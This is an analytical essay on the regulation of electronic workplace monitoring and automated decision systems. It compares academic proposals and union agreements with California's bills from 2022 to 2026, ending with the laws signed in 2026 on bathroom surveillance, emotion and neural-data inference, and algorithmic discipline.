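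"Legal obligations" has a similar problem. Suppose the bank's contract requires the company to film its staff. If a contract counts as a legal obligation, the company and the bank can authorise the monitoring themselves by signing one. A statute could prevent this by counting only duties imposed by legislation or regulation.

Finally, the company might want to dismiss a worker who takes far fewer calls than her colleagues. Her manager must look beyond the monitoring data, but has never seen her work in person, and the call counts, recordings and account log are all electronic. The manager could talk to her, read customers' letters and ask colleagues, and might learn that she gets the most complicated calls. That would be fairer than firing her over her call count. But if these steps revealed nothing, the company would find it hard to show that it had not relied mainly on monitoring.

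### Is disclosure worth much to someone who can't say no?

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, thinks legislators have relied too heavily on transparency. She argues that the European Union's data laws treat workers like consumers, who can use information to make choices. But employment law gives the employer authority to direct the worker, so a worker who learns how a system controls her remains under its control. Dubal bases much of her case in *Data Laws at Work* (2025) on drivers for the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber, who went to court for data about their pay, work and dismissals.

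In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam decided largely in the drivers' favour. Ola explained how it allocated work by listing factors such as cancellation history, distance from the customer and a "fraud probability score", but did not give their weights. By the time Dubal wrote, Uber had paid a heavy penalty for failing to comply but had still not supplied adequate information. Dubal reports that the victories did little to stop unequal pay for the same work or dismissals that drivers considered arbitrary. The companies could also change their systems after disclosing them.

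Uber's refusal partly reflects weak enforcement, and a larger penalty might have led it to comply. Ola's case is stronger evidence for Dubal's argument, because the drivers got an explanation but could do little with it. Still, transparency has helped some drivers. Dubal herself reports that a group that helped drivers request their data got some of them their jobs back, and the cases may help drivers prove that they are employees.

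Dubal and Bernhardt largely agree on the remedy. Like Bernhardt, Dubal takes older labour standards as her model and wants data law to restrict what employers do. In their 2023 letter to the White House, Bernhardt and colleagues praised two state bills because they "move beyond the notice and consent framework" and limit what employers may collect. The 2021 proposals also avoid some of the defects Dubal finds in European law. Employers would have to give notice without waiting for workers to request it. A human would have to do more than approve a largely automated decision, whereas the EU's general data protection law bars only significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing.

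Dubal's criticism of impact assessments applies more directly to Bernhardt's plan. A company that assesses its own system may overlook harms that are profitable and legal, such as paying two drivers different amounts for the same trip. Bernhardt and her co-authors would make employers assess "negative economic impacts", but don't define how much economic harm is too much. Dubal would instead ban automated systems from setting wages, making the rules for dismissal or dismissing anyone. The 2021 report includes earnings among the matters the law should regulate, but leaves pay out of its examples of decisions that employers must not base mainly on an algorithm.

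Mateescu describes this as a difference between minimising data and abolishing some uses of it. Minimisation lets an employer with a good enough reason continue to collect data, while abolitionists hold that some reasons are never good enough. Bernhardt combines the two approaches, proposing to ban off-duty tracking and spying on unions outright and to apply a test of necessity to most other monitoring. That seems sensible because monitoring is so varied, but much then depends on who applies the test.

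Dubal's other argument concerns systems that compare workers with one another. According to leaked documents she cites, Amazon dismissed warehouse workers whose productivity fell into the bottom quarter. A quarter of workers will always be in the bottom quarter, however hard everyone works. Even an accurate notice about such a system might not tell workers what pace would keep their jobs safe. A safety review would help more than disclosure here, because the agency could examine how fast people were working.

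### Monitoring that prevents injuries

In June 2023 the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, answered the same White House request as Bernhardt. Its *Comments Automated Worker Surveillance OSTP Final* (2023) argued that video analytics and panic buttons could protect workers from violence, that sensors could detect toxic gases and dangerous movements, and that monitors tracking heat, humidity and pulse could reduce heat illness. The letter contains no figures for injuries prevented. Clemens offers more evidence, but some of it has little to do with monitoring. In one trial he cites, grocery workers who wore back-support suits reported 30 per cent less back pain, but such suits can support the back without recording anything about the wearer.

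The Chamber's general point is still right, and the 2021 rules reflect it by making workers' safety a permitted purpose. A gas sensor would easily qualify because it needs to measure only the air. An employer could use cameras to deter violence at a shop counter if no milder measure worked. The Chamber also wrote that employers adopt these tools only after rigorously assessing the benefits and risks. If so, a legal duty to make such an assessment should add little to what they already do.

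The rules would obstruct some useful safety devices, though. The rules on algorithms prohibit predictions about a worker's health, with no exception for safety, so they would prohibit a heat monitor that uses a worker's pulse to predict heatstroke. They would also prohibit cameras that detect when a lorry driver is tired, which may count as a "particularly invasive" technology as well. Clemens writes that such systems have shown promise in reducing crashes. Bernhardt and her co-authors surely didn't intend to forbid a heatstroke alarm, and a legislator could add an exception for safety devices that warn the worker and keep no record.

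That last condition matters because employers can reuse safety data. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reviewed comments from 211 people and organisations and found that employers use digital tools to monitor productivity and performance as well as safety and security. In its letter, the Chamber defends monitoring for performance feedback and gives examples of accident prevention. A hotel might have a good reason to track housekeepers continuously, perhaps because an attacker might stop them from reaching the button, but it could still use the record for other purposes.

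The 2021 rules offer only partial protection against this. The hotel would have to declare its purpose and collect only the data that purpose required, and it could not dismiss a housekeeper mainly because of her location record. But the rules do not clearly prohibit the hotel from using data gathered for her safety as one piece of evidence in a disciplinary case. Workers would receive documents when monitoring informs such a decision, which implies that some of these decisions will draw on it.

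Some unions have negotiated a firmer rule. Portside's *‘Constantly Monitored’* reports that the Communications Workers of America won guarantees at some call centres that managers would record calls only for training, not to evaluate or discipline workers. At Deutsche Telekom in Germany, workers won a ban on using data from digital monitoring to discipline or dismiss individuals, and the company may gather performance data only for groups of at least five. Under a similar rule for panic buttons, a hotel could use a housekeeper's location to find her when she is in danger, but not to judge how fast she cleans.

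## What California considered and what it enacted, 2022 to 2026

Union agreements protect only workers who have a union. In 2022 Ash Kalra, a Democrat in the California Assembly, proposed statewide limits on monitoring in AB 1651, the Workplace Technology Accountability Act. The bill had already died when Bernhardt and colleagues, in their 2023 letter to the White House, ranked it and a Massachusetts bill modelled on it as the strongest American proposals for workers' technology rights. The laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 are much narrower than AB 1651.

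### AB 1651 and its opponents

AB 1651 would allow employers to monitor workers electronically only when "strictly necessary" for a permitted purpose, and only by the least invasive means. Employers would have to tell workers in advance how, when and why they would be monitored. CalMatters reported that the bill would also ban facial recognition and any monitoring of workers off duty or on their personal devices. Employers and vendors would have to send impact assessments to the state's labour agency, and workers could sue. The bill covered contractors as well as employees.

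All this closely resembles the 2021 report. Bernhardt and her co-authors wrote that unions and other advocates had informed the bill, but did not claim their report was its source.

The Assembly's labour committee approved the bill by five votes to two on 20 April 2022, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1651* (2022). Its supporters then withdrew it before the privacy committee could hear it. Kalra said talks with sponsors, committee members and others had shown that the issue needed more time.

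The California Chamber of Commerce labelled AB 1651 a "job killer". It warned that lawsuits and fines of $20,000 for each breach of the data rules could wipe out a small business over an honest mistake. It also said every company would need the labour agency to approve its systems, which might take months or years. CalMatters described the agency's role as reviewing assessments, which sounds less onerous.

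Bernhardt and her co-authors defended the right to sue and the agency's powers because these would shift the burden from workers to employers. That is a reason for strong enforcement, but it doesn't address whether $20,000 is a fair penalty for a small firm's first mistake. Kalra could have set a lower penalty for such cases without weakening the rules on monitoring.

CalChamber objected that the bill would reduce workers' privacy. Under the bill, employers could keep worker data only for one of seven reasons, so CalChamber argued that an employer might have to read every personal email sent from a work account to decide whether it could keep the message. The employer might then have to delete emails that would have helped a worker prove harassment or unpaid wages. Kalra and the unions told CalMatters that the bill would restore privacy, but they said this before CalChamber had seen the final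 proposal. Bernhardt and her co-authors did not address the email problem in their 2023 letter. This looks like a drafting fault, since a bill can restrict active monitoring and still let employers store ordinary messages.

CalChamber also thought that "strictly necessary" was too high a standard. A company that tracks its repair technicians can tell customers when to expect them, and one that records calls lets the next agent find out what a customer has already been told. CalChamber accepted that some of this monitoring might not be strictly necessary, but said it was still worth having. Kalra answered the general charge by saying the bill was not anti-technology. Bernhardt and her co-authors wrote that involving workers in decisions about technology "need not and should not be anti-innovation", because workers know a lot about their jobs. This is a good argument for consulting workers,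 but it doesn't settle whether a law should forbid monitoring that is useful but not necessary.

AB 1651 required "independent corroboration" before an employer could discipline or promote someone based on monitoring. CalChamber said this could stop an employer from disciplining a worker caught on a security camera committing a crime. The bill barred only decisions based solely on monitoring, so questioning the worker or a witness might have satisfied the requirement. But the bill did not define corroboration, and Bernhardt and her co-authors did not discuss recordings when they praised it.

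### Separate bills in 2025

In 2025, unions and their allies in the legislature divided the subject among several bills. AB 1221, by Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, was the broadest of the monitoring bills. It would have required employers to give 30 days' written notice before introducing a surveillance tool, restricted how they used the resulting data, and let workers sue.

SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, objected in May 2025 that AB 1221 treated scheduling software and safety systems like far more intrusive tools. It expected small and midsized employers to suffer most from the paperwork and fines. SHRM also said that monitoring tools could reduce bias, but its article gave no figures to support this. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills would cost the state, held the bill, and it formally failed in February 2026.

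SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, got further. It covered automated decision systems, software whose scores or recommendations help employers make decisions about workers. The bill would have required employers to disclose their use of these systems to workers and limited that use in decisions such as dismissal. Both chambers passed SB 7 in September 2025, but Newsom vetoed it the next month. HR Dive reported that he shared McNerney's concern about unregulated systems but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. He also thought the bill did not directly address misuse.

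Bernhardt considers notice the minimum that employers owe workers, but broad notice requirements were one of Newsom's main reasons for the veto. When McNerney tried again in 2026, his bill did not require employers to give notice before using a system.

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which makes rules under the consumer privacy act, also adopted regulations on automated decision-making in 2025. Khan and Bernhardt called them "significantly weakened" and blamed opposition from the technology industry. They wrote that labour, privacy and civil society groups had worked together for several years against weak data privacy rules. They didn't say what the agency had removed, so their complaint is hard to assess.

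### From break rooms to bathrooms

AB 1331, by Assemblymember Sade Elhawary, began as a bill to limit surveillance of workers when they weren't working. The April 2025 version covered bathrooms, locker rooms, break rooms, cafeterias, smoking areas and other places where workers gather off duty. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1331 (Elhawary)* (2025), it also let workers disable surveillance tools in their homes and vehicles during off-duty hours. Workers could sue over violations.

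By July 2025 the bill no longer included a right to sue. It still protected break rooms, cafeterias and off-duty hours from monitoring, although employers could put video cameras without sound in break rooms for workers' safety. They could view the footage only at the request of a worker who appeared in it, the police or a court. At the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331 (Elhawary)* (2025) hearing, business groups said this would hamper investigations of theft and sexual harassment. A harassed worker could have asked for the footage, but an employer who suspected theft would probably have had to call the police before viewing it.

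The Senate put the bill on its inactive file that year without a final vote. SHRM claimed this as a success for its lobbying and said the bill could have made it harder to prevent misconduct and respond to safety concerns. In August 2026 the Senate took up the bill again, now limited to bathrooms, and the Assembly gave final approval, 61 to 7.

GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, contains the final text. An employer may not use a surveillance tool to monitor employees in a workplace bathroom unless a court orders it. Employees may leave tracking devices outside, except when the law requires the employees to remain available during breaks. An employer can require a badge or personal alarm in the bathroom for identification or safety if the device doesn't record sound or video and contains no AI. The law also exempts monitoring that other laws require and some aircraft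 and defence work under federal rules or contracts.

AB 1331 adds only limited protection in bathrooms, partly because an older section of California's Labor Code already barred employers from making audio or video recordings in restrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms. The new law extends the protection to other tools, such as location trackers, but lets employers check "one-time entry and exit". The July 2025 version allowed such checks only for health and safety, and forbade employers to use them to monitor how often someone used the bathroom. The final text contains neither condition, so an employer could argue that it may log each visit.

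Warehouse workers have some protection against the use of such a log. CalMatters reported that a 2021 law, AB 701, requires California warehouses to disclose their quotas and prohibits quotas that penalise workers for taking breaks or using the bathroom.

### Emotions and neural data

Bryan returned in 2026 with AB 1883, which dropped the general notice rules of AB 1221 and concentrated on a few intrusive technologies. The March version would have banned emotion recognition, gait recognition (identifying people by how they walk) and the collection of neural data (measurements of the nervous system). It would have allowed facial recognition only for unlocking devices or secure areas. It would also have barred employers from using surveillance tools to identify workers engaged in legally protected activity, such as organising a union.

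Business groups told the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's hearing on *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) that an ordinary security camera might "identify" a worker engaged in protected activity just by filming her. They also wanted to keep tools that detect calls for help, unsafe driving or theft, and some that analyze workers' gait to plan a more efficient warehouse. Local governments worried about key fobs and workplace chat programs, and said some of the listed technologies evoked science fiction.

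Bryan narrowed the bill's wording in April, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) concluded that the changes appeared to meet many of these concerns. The committee rejected the remark about science fiction because companies already sold such tools. Bryan cited Cogito, software that prompts call-centre workers to sound more empathetic, and said it had monitored workers for the insurers MetLife and Humana.

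In May, AB 1883 still covered facial recognition, gait and protected activity. The final version covered none of these, and amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed the right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)*. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), the law prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees for only two purposes, inferring a person's emotional state and collecting neural data.

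The law probably covers Cogito's prompts if the software judges how a worker feels. If it measures only how fast the worker talks, the vendor could argue that it infers no emotion. The law also states that it does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". The April version protected safety tools only if they did not use AI for a banned purpose. The final wording is looser, and an employer might argue that the law allows scanning faces for anger to prevent violence. The law does not seem to forbid the heatstroke alarm that the 2021 rules would have blocked, since a pulse reading is neither an emotion nor neural data.

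The California Farm Bureau opposed AB 1883, and after the Senate vote it was still describing a much broader bill. In *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), it warned of severe limits on productivity monitoring and of lawsuits by employees. The law contains no general limit on productivity monitoring and doesn't give employees an explicit right to sue.

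### Discipline and dismissal

McNerney's new bill, SB 947, bars an employer from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use output that this person cannot corroborate or finds misleading. The employer must give the employee a written notice with the decision, and she can ask for a description of her own data that the system used.

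This falls well short of the independent assessment that Bernhardt proposed, because the reviewer can corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a program gives a packer a low score because her scanner recorded long gaps between items. The reviewer could confirm the gaps in the scanner log and approve the dismissal. A conscientious reviewer would also ask whether a conveyor belt had broken down, but the law doesn't clearly require that.

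An earlier version of the California Legislature's *SB 947 (McNerney)* was closer to the 2021 rules. It would have required an independent investigation whenever a system had assisted in the decision, and banned the use of customer ratings as the only or primary data for employment decisions. The final text contains neither provision.

SB 947 deals with recordings better than AB 1651 or the 2021 principles. It covers software that produces a simplified result, such as a score, classification or recommendation, so an employer who watches a video of a theft would not need corroboration under this law. The law also makes evasion harder in one respect, because once someone in a legal case shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it either did not rely primarily on the system or followed the rules.

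SB 947 also forbids employers to use these systems to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against them. This restores part of what AB 1883 lost. Bernhardt and her co-authors described "heat maps" that Whole Foods used to predict which of its shops were likely to unionise. SB 947 would apply if the company used such a prediction to punish a worker, but probably not if it only made the map.

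Union members can be exempt if their contract clearly waives the law and protects them from algorithmic management. This exemption is compatible with Bernhardt's objection to individual consent because the union agrees to the waiver on the workers' behalf.

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that CalChamber opposed SB 947 over compliance costs and possible penalties. It is unclear how often employers will have to follow the bill. SHRM cited a 2023 ResumeBuilder.com survey in which three-quarters of California companies had dismissed workers based on monitoring data. This is hard to reconcile with the HR Policy Association's finding that most of its respondents used no such data in employment decisions.

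### What the law requires now

AB 1331 and AB 1883 take effect on 1 January 2027 and SB 947 on 1 July 2027. The table compares the 2021 proposals with these three laws and the consumer privacy act, which was already in force.

| Subject | 2021 proposal | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Detailed notice of any monitoring, filed with agencies | Businesses under the privacy act must say what data they collect and why; SB 947 adds notice after some disciplinary decisions |
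| Permitted purposes | Core business tasks, workers' safety and legal duties, if strictly necessary | No list of purposes; the privacy act limits collection to what a business's purpose reasonably requires |
| Off-duty tracking | Banned | No ban in the new laws |
| Facial recognition | Banned in monitoring | No ban in the new laws |
| Emotion inference | Banned | AB 1883 bans it when employers use AI, with unclear wording on safety |
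| Human decisions | Independent assessment; no reliance mainly on monitoring data | SB 947 requires human corroboration, which may use the same data |
| Right to sue | Yes | No explicit right in the new laws |

The Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's labour code, and public prosecutors can enforce all three laws. The penalty is $500 per violation under one law and up to $500 per violation under the other two, AB 1331 and AB 1883. Earlier versions of those two bills applied the penalty per employee, so a company that unlawfully monitored 300 people could have owed $150,000. Under the final wording, the total will depend on how the authorities count violations.

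Workers may still be able to sue indirectly under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for some labour code penalties on the state's behalf. The new laws do not mention the act, so the courts may have to decide whether it applies.

All three laws protect only employees, whereas AB 1651 and the early versions of AB 1331 and AB 1883 also covered independent contractors. The new laws define employing someone broadly, so they may cover some people whom companies call contractors, but they would not cover genuine contractors.

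The invented call centre could therefore do most of what it wanted in California in 2027. None of the three new laws would stop it from filming staff at home, matching their faces to photographs, logging keystrokes or tracking phones after work. If the privacy act covers the company, it would have to disclose the monitoring and justify how much data it collected. It could not use AI to judge whether a worker sounded unhappy, at least without a safety reason. Before it dismissed someone mainly because of a software score, a manager would have to corroborate the score.

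### Bernhardt's view of the new laws

Before any of these three bills became law, Khan and Bernhardt had called 2025 "something of a watershed moment". State legislators had introduced several hundred bills on workplace technology, but none of the broad bills on monitoring and algorithmic management became law that year. Khan and Bernhardt valued these bills as precedents and noted that SB 7 was among the first of its kind to reach any governor. They also expected more lobbying by technology companies and more state laws that would help companies adopt AI while giving workers only weak protections.

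After Newsom signed the 2026 laws, Bernhardt told the journalist Brian Merchant that this was "a breakthrough moment in tech policy". She credited California's unions, whose labour federation had sponsored all three bills. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Merchant (2026) also quoted her saying that much more remained to be done.

"Breakthrough" is a fair word for SB 947, which McNerney's office described as the first law of its kind in the country, but a generous one for a bathroom law that overlaps with an existing ban on recording. Bernhardt also said there were "literally no rules of the road" for monitoring and algorithmic management, which was too strong for California because the privacy act and the warehouse quota law already applied there. In 2023 she and her co-authors had called the privacy act a first step towards workers' data rights and the quota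 law noteworthy.

Newsom vetoed other bills that week. One would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affected their members, giving the unions time to bargain over it.
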